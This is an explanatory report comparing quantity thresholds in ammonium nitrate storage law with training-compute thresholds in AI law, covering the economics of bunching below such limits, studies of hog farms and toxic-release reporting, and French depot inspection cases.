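# Staying just below regulatory thresholds in chemical storage and AI training

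## What are the thresholds, and what changes when one is crossed?

Safety law often applies only above a stated quantity. Someone who keeps a few bags of fertiliser in a shed has no special duties, but the operator of a depot holding several thousand tonnes must show the authorities how it would prevent an explosion and what would happen if one occurred. Laws on advanced artificial intelligence set a similar threshold for computing, measured as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Both quantities are proxies for danger, with the advantage that people can measure them before anything goes wrong.

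Sites and models fall below a threshold for different reasons. Many are simply small. Some operators could have exceeded the threshold but chose not to. Others may have split one chemical stock or one training effort so that each part looks small. A count of the sites or models below a threshold doesn't show how many belong to each group.

### Ammonium nitrate and its grades

Ammonium nitrate is a white crystalline solid, usually made by reacting nitric acid with ammonia. Its high nitrogen content, 35% by weight, makes it a good fertiliser. Nearly pure, porous granules of it are also a cheap base for an explosive used in quarries and public works, which is made by adding fuel oil. When heated, ammonium nitrate decomposes into gases, some of them toxic, and the decomposition can accelerate into an explosion. According to Vie publique's *Gestion des risques liés à la présence d’ammonitrates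 dans les ports*, a 2021 report by two French government inspectorates, combustible material greatly increases the risk, and confinement, fine particles and traces of chlorine compounds or certain metals also contribute.

The same report describes three accidents. In Toulouse in 2001, 300 tonnes of substandard material exploded and killed 31 people. In Beirut in 2020, 2,750 tonnes of almost pure ammonium nitrate, meant for explosives, killed 204 people, according to the report. In Saint-Romain-en-Jarez in 2003, a farm store holding only 2 or 3 tonnes next to combustibles blew up. Tonnage alone is therefore a rough guide to the danger, and the rules set different tonnage thresholds for different grades.

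The main European rules are in the Seveso III Directive of 2012, the EU's law on sites with enough dangerous material to cause a major accident. For each substance it sets a qualifying quantity at which duties begin, and for most substances a second, higher one at which heavier duties begin. These are the lower tier and the upper tier. The quantities apply to an establishment, meaning the whole location under one operator's control. Ammonium nitrate has four entries, which the Irish Health and Safety Authority publishes with their definitions:

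- Compound fertilisers capable of self-sustaining decomposition: 5,000 tonnes for the lower tier and 10,000 for the upper. These mix ammonium nitrate with phosphate or potash, and once a hot spot starts a reaction it can creep through the whole heap.
- Fertiliser grade: 1,250 and 5,000 tonnes. This is the strong agricultural product, in general with more than 24.5% nitrogen from ammonium nitrate, and it must pass a test of resistance to detonation.
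- Technical grade: 350 and 2,500 tonnes. This covers the purer material with very little combustible content, along with solutions of more than 80% ammonium nitrate.
- "Off-specs" material: 10 and 50 tonnes. Here belong factory rejects, returned fertiliser that no longer meets its specification, and fertiliser that fails the detonation test.

The lower-tier threshold for fertiliser grade is 125 times the one for off-specs material. The 300 tonnes at Toulouse would be six times today's upper-tier quantity for off-specs material, but less than a quarter of the lower-tier quantity for fertiliser grade. Britain has kept the same four pairs of figures since leaving the EU, according to *Ammonium nitrate and COMAH* from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). COMAH is the British version of Seveso.

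A product can also fall outside the scheme because of its composition. Fertiliser diluted with limestone to 28% nitrogen or less is not covered by the fertiliser-grade entry, and the French inspectorates' table lists no quantity for such medium-strength products under the Seveso directive. France has set its own upper-tier threshold of 5,000 tonnes for them.

An operator that reaches the lower tier must notify the authorities of the substances it holds, and write and carry out a major-accident prevention policy. At the upper tier, it must also produce a full safety report that analyses the possible accidents and shows that it has the means to prevent or contain them. It must write an internal emergency plan, give the authorities information for their emergency plan outside the site, and actively inform the neighbours. Upper-tier sites are also inspected more often. In France, according to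 Vie publique, inspectors visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites once every three years.

The thresholds apply to the largest amount present, or likely to be present, at any one time, and there is a rule for adding different substances together. Exactly 1,250 tonnes of fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate is enough to put a site in the lower tier.

### Lower steps in national law

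A site below Seveso's lower tier may still be regulated under France's own system of classified installations, whose thresholds start much lower. The lighter requirement is a declaration, in which the operator tells the authorities about the store and follows national technical rules. The authorities cannot refuse as long as it does so. For ammonium nitrate, an approved body must also check the store when it opens and every five years after that. An authorisation is a permit from the prefect, the state's representative in the department, with site-specific conditions and studies of the site's hazards and environmental impact.

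The 2021 inspectorates' report gave the thresholds for high-strength fertiliser (more than 28% nitrogen) as 250 tonnes for a declaration and 1,250 tonnes for an authorisation. It recommended a lower authorisation threshold for loose high-strength fertiliser and raised the possibility of a lower declaration threshold. In 2022 the government drafted an order for stores that a planned decree would newly bring under declaration, and Actu-Environnement's *Arrêté du XXX modifiant l’arrêté ministériel du 6 juillet 2006* reproduces the draft. A report from the Ministère de la Transition écologique (2024) proposed ending the loose form and set out two scenarios for high-strength fertiliser in general, one with a lower declaration threshold and one that eliminated the product.

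The official list as of June 2026, the Direction générale de la prévention des risques' *Nomenclature des installations classées* (2026), still has both the 250-tonne and the 1,250-tonne thresholds. The 250-tonne threshold for declaration counts only loose high-strength fertiliser. Otherwise, a store must declare from 500 tonnes, counted across the main classes of ammonium nitrate fertiliser. A store with 249 tonnes loose and 250 tonnes in bags would need no declaration under this heading.

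The United States has two programmes where Europe has one directive. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) runs Process Safety Management to protect workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the Risk Management Program to protect the surrounding community and the environment. Process Safety Management has 14 management elements, including a written analysis of what could go wrong in the process and a plan for involving employees. The EPA programme has three levels, with stricter requirements where the threat to the surroundings is greater.

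OSHA's *Process Safety Management and Risk Management Plan Regulatory Requirements* puts the two lists of chemicals side by side. For anhydrous ammonia, the pure gas that refrigeration plants and fertiliser dealers use, both thresholds are 10,000 pounds, or about 4.5 tonnes. Seveso's lower tier begins at 50 tonnes, eleven times as much. Ammonium nitrate is on neither American list, so storing it does not bring a site under either programme, however large the amount.

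### Counting the arithmetic in a training run

An AI model covered by these laws consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens and adjusts the parameters until its predictions improve. The arithmetic this takes is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare the total number of FLOP to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second.

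Developers and regulators can estimate the total from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the work per parameter and token. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so 2 operations. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change costs roughly twice as much, so 4 more.

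Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer planning a model with 100 billion parameters can also use the formula to calculate in advance that it will reach 10^25 FLOP at about 17 trillion tokens.

The estimate applies to the main training run of a model that uses all its parameters on every token. For models that use only some of them, N is the number of parameters used per token. The estimate leaves out later stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which the laws below include to varying degrees.

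Pistillo and colleagues argue that compute is a practical basis for regulation because it is quantifiable, developers can estimate it before training, and others can verify it afterwards. Large amounts also cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. They acknowledge that compute does not track every risk and that better algorithms can reach the same ability with less of it. They would use a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with some mechanism for updating it.

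### The compute thresholds now in law

President Biden set the first compute threshold in government policy, 10^26 operations, in an executive order in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 1047, a bill with the same threshold, passed the legislature in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Three statutes now matter, one European and two American.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Providers of such models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing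 (deliberate attempts to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

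California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 operations to train. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. If a developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous year, the developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise its risk assessments. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

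New York's RAISE Act originally covered a model only if it met two tests, 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments align the law with California's and give the state's Department of Financial Services power to make and enforce rules. The amended law has no cost test, so cheaper computing will no longer take a model out of scope.

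The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, has been enacted but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It keeps some features of its own, including a 72-hour deadline for developers to report a critical safety incident. Developers above the $500 million threshold must also file a disclosure statement with the state, renew it every two years and pay a share of the cost of supervision. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only from these large developers. A smaller company that trains a model above 10^26 operations therefore has duties under the law but does not face those penalties.

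| Rule | Quantity | Main duties it brings | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seveso III, lower tier | Ammonium nitrate: 5,000, 1,250, 350 or 10 t, by grade | Notification, accident prevention policy | In force |
| Seveso III, upper tier | Ammonium nitrate: 10,000, 5,000, 2,500 or 50 t, by grade | Safety report, emergency plans, public information | In force |
| French classified installations | High-strength fertiliser: 250 t loose (otherwise 500 t); 1,250 t | Declaration; authorisation | In force |
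| OSHA Process Safety Management | Anhydrous ammonia: 10,000 lb | 14 management elements | In force |
| EPA Risk Management Program | Anhydrous ammonia: 10,000 lb | Risk management at one of three levels | In force |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Model report, incident reports; risk framework for large developers | In force |
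| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | As in California, plus 72-hour reports and a disclosure statement | From 1 January 2027 |

An operator that has crossed into a higher chemical storage tier can leave it again, perhaps for good, by shipping material out and lowering the maximum amount it is likely to hold. Training compute only accumulates, so a model that has used 1.1 × 10^26 operations can't drop back below the threshold. A developer that wants to stay below it has to make that decision before or during training. Intention is also part of the test in New York, so a company already counts as a frontier developer if it has begun training a model and intends to use enough computing power to cross the threshold.

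## Why would anyone stop just short of a threshold?

A depot with 1,249 tonnes of fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate has no Seveso duties. One more tonne puts it in the lower tier, where the duties take money and staff time every year. Economists call this a notch, a point where a small increase in quantity causes a jump in cost. Notches give people a reason to stop just below the line, and the resulting cluster is called bunching. Notches are common in tax, and *Buenas notches* (Slemrod 2013) classifies them. Tax economists developed the methods for measuring bunching, and *Bunching* (Kleven 2016) reviews how researchers have since applied them in other fields.

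### An invented depot

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a depot earns €300 a year for each tonne it stores, up to the amount its customers want, and must spend a fixed €60,000 a year on safety work once it stores 1,250 tonnes or more. The operator can store everything its customers want and pay the €60,000, or stop at 1,249 tonnes and turn some business away.

| Tonnes customers want | Yearly profit if the depot stores it all | Yearly profit if it stops at 1,249 t | Better choice |
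|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | €330,000 | €374,700 | Stop short |
| 1,400 | €360,000 | €374,700 | Stop short |
| 1,450 | €375,000 | €374,700 | Almost equal |
| 1,600 | €420,000 | €374,700 | Cross |

Crossing pays only if the extra tonnes earn back the fixed cost. The break-even point is where

300 × (Q − 1,250) = 60,000, so Q = 1,450

and Q is the tonnage the operator would hold if there were no rule. Everyone who would otherwise hold between 1,250 and 1,450 tonnes does better by stopping just under 1,250. Operators who want more than that cross the threshold and pay.

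The width of this range is the fixed cost divided by the earnings per tonne. If the duties cost only €15,000, the range shrinks to 50 tonnes. If the tonnes above 1,250 earn only €150 each, perhaps because they go to less profitable customers, it widens to 400 tonnes. An AI developer can do the same kind of calculation for a training run.

The incentive to stop just short of the threshold depends on the jump in cost there. Suppose the law instead charged €40 a year for each tonne above 1,250. An extra tonne would still earn €260, so nobody in this example would have a reason to stop. Economists call this change of rate a kink, and it gives a much weaker incentive to bunch than a notch does.

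### Estimating what would have happened without the rule

Nobody can observe how much each depot would have held without the threshold, so researchers estimate how the amounts would have been distributed across all depots. This estimate is called the counterfactual distribution.

In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) developed a way to measure how people respond to notches, using Pakistani tax returns from 2006 to 2008, about a million a year. They published the work in 2013 as *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*. When a self-employed person's income passed a bracket limit, the higher tax rate applied to all of it, not only the part above the limit. At 300,000 rupees the rate rose by 2.5 percentage points, so earning one more rupee added about 7,500 rupees in tax.

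They counted the taxpayers in narrow income bands and excluded the bands around each limit, where the limit had affected the counts. Then they fitted a smooth curve to the remaining bands and extended it across the excluded ones. The excess is the number of taxpayers observed just below the limit minus the number on the curve. The gap is the shortfall relative to the curve just above the limit.

Suppose the curve predicts 10 of the invented depots in every 50-tonne band. Four bands lie between 1,250 and 1,450 tonnes, so 40 depots have a reason to stop short. If they all do, the band just below 1,250 tonnes contains 50 depots instead of 10 and the four bands above are empty, so the excess and the gap are both 40.

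In practice, some people remain in the gap just above a threshold. In Pakistan, people with incomes just above each limit could have worked less and kept more money, but 50 to 80% of the self-employed people who would have been in that range stayed there anyway, as did about 90% of wage earners. Kleven and Waseem attribute this to frictions, such as the cost of changing one's affairs and not knowing or noticing the rule. People who had filed returns before were less likely to make this mistake.

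Frictions hide part of the response, and analysts can use the gap to estimate how much. Suppose half of the 40 depots stay where they are, because of a long lease or because the manager has never read the regulations. The excess is then only 20. An analyst finds 5 depots in each band above the threshold where the curve predicts 10. The analyst infers that only half of the operators responded, and divides 20 by 0.5 to get 40. By the same reasoning, Kleven and Waseem estimated that without frictions the bunching would have been two to five times as large among the self-employed and ten times as large among wage earners.

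*The Bunching Estimator Cannot Identify the Taxable Income Elasticity* (Blomquist and Newey, 2017) showed that bunching at a kink cannot reveal how strongly people respond to tax unless the researcher assumes something about the underlying distribution. A notch is easier to work with because the gap provides a second measurement, but the researcher still has to guess the shape of the distribution across the range left out. Observing the same organisations repeatedly causes another problem. *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* (Marx, 2018) found that standard methods overestimated bunching among charities, because an organisation's size in one year depends on its size the year before, as is surely true of storage depots too.

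### Four ways to declare 1,249 tonnes

If an operator's customers want 1,400 tonnes and it declares 1,249, it has to do something about the other 151. A register of declared stocks would look the same whatever it did.

The operator could actually hold less, by selling less or by ordering smaller loads more often. That leaves less material to explode, and some regulators, including OSHA, recommend cutting stock for that reason. But the safety gain can be small. Going from 1,400 tonnes to 1,249 cuts the stock by 11% and frees the operator from the duty to have a prevention policy. A well-run store of 1,400 tonnes may be safer than a badly run one of 1,249, and more frequent deliveries mean more unloading.

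It could move the 151 tonnes to another store, which could reduce the danger or increase it. The total amount is unchanged, but if the two stores are too far apart to explode together, the worst single accident is smaller. However, an accident can now happen in two places, and the second may be less well kept or closer to houses. Even a very small store can blow up, as the one at Saint-Romain-en-Jarez did.

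The company could also leave the fertiliser where it is and divide it on paper, for instance by leasing a corner of the shed to a sister company. If the authorities accept this, the company avoids the duties without reducing the danger. Kleven and Waseem found something similar in Pakistan, where taxpayers who got more than half of their income from self-employment paid higher rates on all of it. An unusual number reported a share just under 50%, having shifted income from one category to the other.

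Finally, the operator could hold 1,400 tonnes and report 1,249. This is worse than declaring the true amount, because the emergency services would plan for the wrong quantity. Chemical spills in Massachusetts are a documented case of favourable scoring. The party responsible for a spill hires a licensed contractor to score how serious it is, and the score determines how closely the government oversees the clean-up. Marion and West (2023), in *Socioeconomic Disparities in Privatized Pollution Remediation*, found that the scores bunch just below the thresholds for oversight.

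Only the real cut reliably reduces the amount that could explode. To tell it from the others, an investigator needs a second record that the operator doesn't control. Kleven and Waseem had such a record for wage earners, because employers reported wages separately. They compared the two sets of figures and estimated that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was a real change in earnings. For a depot, the supplier's delivery records could serve the same purpose.

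### Hog farms with just under 2,500 animals

The best-measured case in environmental regulation is hog farming. Manure from large hog farms can pollute rivers and drinking water. In 2003 the EPA tightened its rules under the Clean Water Act to require every farm with 2,500 or more hogs weighing at least 55 pounds (25 kg) to seek a permit. Large farms also had to limit the manure they spread to what the soil and crops could use, and for some this meant renting more land or trucking manure away. The 2,500-hog threshold already existed, which helps the research because the cost of crossing it rose while the threshold stayed the same.

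In the conference paper *Effects of Clean Water Act Regulations on Firm-Level Decisions in Agriculture*, US Department of Agriculture economists Sneeringer and Key (2010) studied how farms respond to a regulatory limit, starting from a model much like the depot example. The model has an "unprofitable zone" just above the limit. A farm in that zone should either shrink to the limit or grow until its extra income covers the cost of the rules, so the limit can make some farms larger.

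*Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (Sneeringer and Key, 2011) used individual farm records from the national agricultural censuses of 1997, 2002 and 2007. It included only farms that raise pigs to market weight, because piglets under 55 pounds have a separate limit. It used a regression-discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden break at the cut-off in an otherwise smooth pattern.

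Sneeringer and Key (2012) reported in *Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size Just Below Regulatory Cutoff*, a summary for the department, that the distribution of farm sizes was smooth across the 2,500-hog limit before the 2003 rules but broke sharply there in 2007. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Going Half Hog* (2012), the study found that 7.7% of the farms that would otherwise have had between 2,500 and 5,000 hogs had stayed below 2,500. Among new farms the figure was 10.5%. The higher figure for new farms fits the idea of frictions, since someone who has already paid for a barn can't easily make it smaller, while a newcomer can choose any size.

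The rate also varied between states, at around 20% in Ohio and Missouri but less than 3% in Nebraska and Wisconsin. States apply and enforce the federal rules differently, so the researchers couldn't attribute the avoidance to any particular rule.

A standard modern barn holds 1,200 hogs and two hold 2,400, just below the limit, so farms of that size would be common even if nobody cared about permits. In the 2010 paper, Sneeringer and Key therefore compared farms of about 2,400 hogs with farms of about 1,200 and 3,600, which also fill whole barns but are far from the limit. All three sizes were more common than the smooth curve predicted. But by 2007 the excess at 2,400 had grown much larger, without the same rise at the other two sizes.

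The preliminary estimate was that 7.6% of all farms the rules could have covered avoided them. Correcting for standard barns lowered the estimate to 4.6%, or about 153 farms, so these barns accounted for about two-fifths of the apparent avoidance. The published 7.7% is a share of a narrower group of farms.

The effect is real but modest, since more than nine in ten farms in the relevant range did not stop short. Sneeringer and Key point out that staying small is a legal way to comply. Their data measure each farm's size, so they don't show whether the missing pigs were never raised or were raised on another farm.

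The rules seem to have had some effect on the farms they did cover. Chen, Lade and colleagues (2025), in *Size-based regulation and water quality*, linked records of Iowa hog farms to data from water monitors and found that the 2003 rules reduced ammonia concentrations downstream of large farms by 6 to 8 percentage points. Even so, Lade said in a statement from Ohio State University that size-based rules can have unintended consequences and that these ones "probably deserve a rethink".

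### Plants that drop out of a chemical register

A related study of chemicals concerns reporting rather than storage. Many American industrial plants must publish how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. Whether a plant must report a chemical depends on how much of it the plant uses. The duty applies if it manufactures or processes more than 25,000 pounds (11 tonnes) a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) in some other way. A plant whose other use falls from 10,500 pounds to 9,900 can drop off the federal register while releasing almost as much as before.

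Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, studied Massachusetts, where plants also have to report the amounts they use. She estimated that up to 40% of the apparent fall in toxic releases could have come from plants that no longer had to report. This upper limit assumes that those plants went on releasing as much as they last reported. When she ranked plants by their releases and divided them into four equal groups, the threshold could put a plant in the wrong group up to 45% of the time.

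Massachusetts also asks plants why they have stopped reporting a chemical. In the 1990s, plants gave a reason in about a third of cases, and in two-thirds of those they said they still used the chemical but in an amount below the threshold. A plant just above a threshold can easily drift below it when orders are slow, so this doesn't show that plants cut their use to avoid reporting. The study is better evidence that thresholds distort public data than that companies deliberately stay below them.

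These thresholds apply to the amount used over a year, unlike Seveso's, so a plant can't get below them by taking smaller, more frequent deliveries.

### What a cluster can prove about motive

A cluster below a threshold can show that the threshold changed a group's behaviour, but not which members responded. If half of the operators in the depot example don't respond, 30 depots end up in the band just under 1,250 tonnes. Ten would have been there anyway and 20 stopped short, but the count doesn't show which are which.

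Some clusters have nothing to do with the law. Almost 60% of self-employed taxpayers in the Pakistani data reported their income in whole thousands, and there was a large cluster at 250,000 rupees, where the tax rate didn't change. Because the tax limits were also round numbers, Kleven and Waseem used the clusters at similar round numbers where the tax rate stayed the same to estimate how many people would have reported the limit out of habit. A depot manager who declares 1,200 tonnes may likewise be rounding, or may have two bays that hold 600 tonnes each.

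Corrections of this kind can remove some real avoidance along with the effect of barn sizes, as they would if builders settled on 1,200-hog barns partly because two of them fit under 2,500. Comparing the same population before and after a rule change is a better test, provided habits and standard sizes stay the same. When a 2008 reform removed the old notches for Pakistani wage earners, the excess and the gap at those incomes also disappeared, which is hard to explain by a liking for round numbers.

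Even when people respond to the threshold itself, their reason may not be financial. In *Reference Points for Retirement Behavior*, Seibold (2021) studied 644 points at which German pension benefits change and found that financial incentives alone could not explain why so many people retire at the official ages. He argues that people treat those ages as reference points. Similarly, a storage operator might treat a legal limit as the proper maximum for a depot without working out what it would cost to exceed it.

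The absence of a cluster just below a threshold proves little either. Frictions can hide most of a response, and small populations don't give a smooth curve for comparison. Sneeringer and Key made estimates only for states with at least 100 suitable farms in each census, and many countries will have far fewer large fertiliser depots. To show that a particular operator held back on purpose, an investigator needs evidence about that operator, such as a planning document that mentions the limit, or stock records that level off at 1,249 tonnes every spring while customers wait for deliveries.

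## Is ammonium nitrate kept just below the major-hazard thresholds?

The grain cooperative Centre Ouest Céréales runs a silo and a fertiliser store close to a railway line and houses at Les Ormes, in western France. The site was a lower-tier Seveso establishment until April 2016, when the prefect issued an order that limits its high-strength ammonium nitrate to 1,249 tonnes, one tonne below the lower-tier threshold. The order took the site out of Seveso altogether, according to the *Rapport de l'Inspection des installations classées* (2024), which DREAL Nouvelle-Aquitaine, the regional environmental inspectorate, wrote after a visit that April.

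The figure of 1,249 tonnes was very likely chosen with the threshold in mind. Standard barn sizes explained some of the hog farms with 2,400 animals, but storage capacity doesn't explain the figure at Les Ormes. The order allows ammonium nitrate fertiliser in a concrete building with room for 1,140 tonnes and on an outdoor area with room for 1,000, a total of 2,140 tonnes. The cooperative may use some of that space for up to 1,000 tonnes of a weaker fertiliser.

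The inspection report, however, does not record the motive for the limit, who proposed it, or how much fertiliser the cooperative held before 2016. The inspectors found that the stock complied with the order but didn't give the tonnage, so it may have been close to the limit or well below it. The prefect's order could look the same whether or not the cooperative had reduced its stock. For example, a cooperative that never held more than 700 tonnes could accept a limit of 1,249 and end its Seveso duties without removing any fertiliser, while one that used to hold 1,800 tonnes would have made a real cut.

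Les Ormes still needs an authorisation, and in 2024 inspectors asked it to fix its electrical installations and a broken fire hose. A store with nothing else on site that requires authorisation would gain more by stopping at 1,249 tonnes. In France, the authorisation and major-hazard thresholds for this fertiliser are both 1,250 tonnes, so the store would avoid both sets of duties.

The second site is at Le Teil, in the Rhône valley, where the company Duroure 7 mixes fertilisers for vineyards, market gardens and orchards. The declaration rules for ammonium nitrate stopped applying to it in March 2014. Inspectors visited in November 2024, and DREAL Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes' *Rapport de l'Inspection des installations classées* (2024) describes a single ammonium nitrate bay that holds up to 130 tonnes. The inspectors concluded that the site could not reach the 500-tonne declaration threshold even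 if they counted its mixed products. Its capacity is far below the threshold, and again the inspectors gave no reason for the 2014 change.

Le Teil is more useful as evidence of how safety changes when the rules stop applying to a site. The company has kept up most of the good practices. It stores pallets and incompatible chemicals well away from the nitrate and has extinguishers in every building, and the fire service has a plan for the site. But the company no longer maintains its fire detection system, because it is no longer required to. The building also lacks the smoke vents that a declared store must have. The inspectors raised no objections and suggested only a sign outside so that firefighters would know the building contains ammonium nitrate.

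None of the sources shows an operator deliberately keeping ammonium nitrate just below a threshold to avoid safety duties. Les Ormes comes closest, since somebody clearly set its limit with the threshold in mind. Two sites are too few to show how common such limits are. British depots face the same 1,250-tonne threshold and so have the same incentive, but that alone doesn't show that any of them has acted on it.

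A statistical study might show whether stores cluster just below 1,250 tonnes, because those between the 250-tonne declaration threshold and 1,250 tonnes are supposed to be on a national register. The 2021 report by two government inspectorates, *Gestion des risques liés à la présence d'ammonitrates dans les ports maritimes*, counted 419 sites that were on the register for ammonium nitrate fertiliser and needed no heavier permit for anything else, though some entries were out of date. The same method would not work at 250 tonnes, because stores just below that threshold do not have to be declared.

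### Deliberate avoidance of other fertiliser rules

The French fertiliser trade has openly avoided a different rule, on packaging. European law requires high-strength ammonium nitrate with the CE mark to reach the farmer in bags. The mark is optional, and the French national standard allows the same product to be sold loose. According to *Gestion des risques*, sellers in France generally did without the CE mark to avoid the bagging requirement. Three senators, Filleul, Martin and Tabarot (2022), reported in *Risques liés au transport de produits à base de nitrate d'ammonium* that about a third of the high-strength fertiliser used in France is loose.

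The inspectors state the motive here, but no motive is given for Les Ormes. Storing fertiliser loose is also less safe, because it picks up contaminants more easily and is harder to move away from a fire.

Ports may be another example. French seaports ban operators from unloading loose high-strength fertiliser onto the quay. Philippe Merle, head of the environment ministry's technological risks service, told the senators that the inspectorates had found signs that operators may be getting around this ban at river ports, notably ones right next to seaports. Senator Tabarot raised a similar worry about railways. Seveso doesn't count goods in transit, so it doesn't cover wagons of dangerous goods even when they stand in a marshalling yard for so long that the yard is in practice a store, while it still covers the factories next door. He mentioned one yard in the Rhône department and asked the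 officials whether they knew of others.

In these cases, operators change the label or the location, or may do so, and end up under lighter rules. The cases make it more believable that a depot manager would pay attention to the 1,250-tonne threshold, but they don't show that any manager has.

### Stores too small to declare

Most stores are probably below the lower French threshold simply because they are small. *Gestion des risques* notes that stores under 250 tonnes are unregulated, although the explosive potential of high-strength fertiliser "reste important" (remains large). A store with 499 tonnes in bags and nothing else is also unregulated.

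"Unregulated" here refers to the storage, since the product must still meet a standard. Storing as little as 10 tonnes of fertiliser that no longer meets the standard requires an authorisation. But a farmer with 200 tonnes of loose fertiliser that does meet it has none of the duties of a declared store, such as keeping an up-to-date stock list for the fire service, keeping fuel and wood out of the building, and having the fire detectors checked every year.

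Farmers often store tens of tonnes, according to the inspectorates. The most common high-strength product in France is 33.5% nitrogen, so 249 tonnes contain about 83 tonnes of nitrogen. At an assumed 170 kg of nitrogen per hectare, that is roughly enough for 490 hectares. Few French farms are anywhere near that size, so most farmers who store less than 250 tonnes probably do so because they don't need more, not to avoid the threshold.

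These stores still matter for safety. The inspectorates found records of nearly 200 incidents involving ammonium nitrate on farms, many of them fires, but no explosion since Saint-Romain-en-Jarez in 2003. They attribute the absence of explosions partly to firefighters, who are very alert to the danger, but found that farmers knew little about it. The safety data sheets supplied with the product run to about thirty pages, with only a few lines on storage.

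Even so, the inspectorates thought it would be disproportionate to bring every farm store under the rules for classified installations. They proposed teaching farmers a few simple principles, such as keeping the fertiliser away from straw, tyres and fuel tanks, and not shutting it in an unventilated room. A 2004 government report had proposed regulating farm stores through the agriculture ministry instead, but the government did not follow that advice.

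### Accidents with less than 250 tonnes

Several deadly explosions involved less ammonium nitrate than a French operator is now allowed to store without declaring it. The table's figures for West come from Filleul and colleagues, and the rest come from *Gestion des risques*.

| Accident | Amount | What set it off | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knurow, Poland, 1921 | 30 t | Workers used explosives to break up caked fertiliser | 19 dead |
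| Tessenderlo, Belgium, 1942 | 150 t | The same practice | 189 dead |
| Toulouse, France, 2001 | 300 t | Unknown | 31 dead, more than 2,000 injured |
| Saint-Romain-en-Jarez, France, 2003 | A few tonnes | A fire at a farm store | Nearly 30 firefighters injured |
| West, Texas, 2013 | 150 t | A fire | 15 dead, 200 injured |

Only the Toulouse stock, which was substandard, exceeded 250 tonnes. The list includes only bad accidents, so it can't show how likely a small store is to explode. Most ammonium nitrate caught in a fire decomposes without exploding. The two oldest cases also involved a practice that no competent operator would use today.

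Accounts differ on the amount of ammonium nitrate at Saint-Romain-en-Jarez. The inspectorates wrote of 2 or 3 tonnes in one passage and "a few tonnes" in others, Merle told the senators it was 10 tonnes, and the senators' own list gives 35 tonnes. All these figures are far below the declaration threshold.

A standard rule in blast engineering helps to compare the sizes. The distance at which an explosion does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the mass that explodes:

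R₂ / R₁ = (M₂ / M₁)^(1/3)

where R is the distance and M is the mass. For 249 tonnes against the 300 at Toulouse, the ratio is 0.83^(1/3), or about 0.94. If all of it exploded with the same force per tonne, an undeclared store of 249 tonnes would therefore do the same damage at 94% of the distance. The explosion at Toulouse did serious damage up to 5 km away. Sound fertiliser is much harder to set off than the material there, so this is a comparison of the worst case and not of the likely one. For 1,249 tonnes against 1,250, the difference in distance is about 0.03%.

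By the same formula, an explosion of half the mass reaches 79% as far and endangers 63% of the area. If an operator moves half its stock to a distant site, the worst single explosion is therefore smaller, but the two danger zones together cover 126% of the original area.

Dividing stocks can be good practice, and *Gestion des risques* lists it as a precaution. A French order of February 2022 tightened the rules for bagged fertiliser on seaport quays, where the bags must be kept in stacks of limited size with gaps between them. Separate stacks on one site make a large explosion less likely but don't change the site's legal status, because the Seveso thresholds apply to the total held at the establishment. Dividing the stock between two distant sites may also bring each site below a threshold.

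### West, Texas, was a gap in coverage

In 2013, a fire at a fertiliser depot in West, a small Texas town, caused the ammonium nitrate stored there to explode. Filleul and colleagues give the amount as 150 tonnes, but the tonnages in their list aren't reliable. For the Texas City disaster of 1947, the list gives 32.5 tonnes. This appears to be the fertiliser's nitrogen percentage copied into the wrong place, because the inspectorates' table describes the product there as "ammonitrates 32,5" and gives no weight.

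Neither of the two main American programmes lists ammonium nitrate, so the exact amount at West made no difference to whether they applied. Because they set no threshold for the chemical, West is evidence of a gap in coverage rather than of threshold avoidance.

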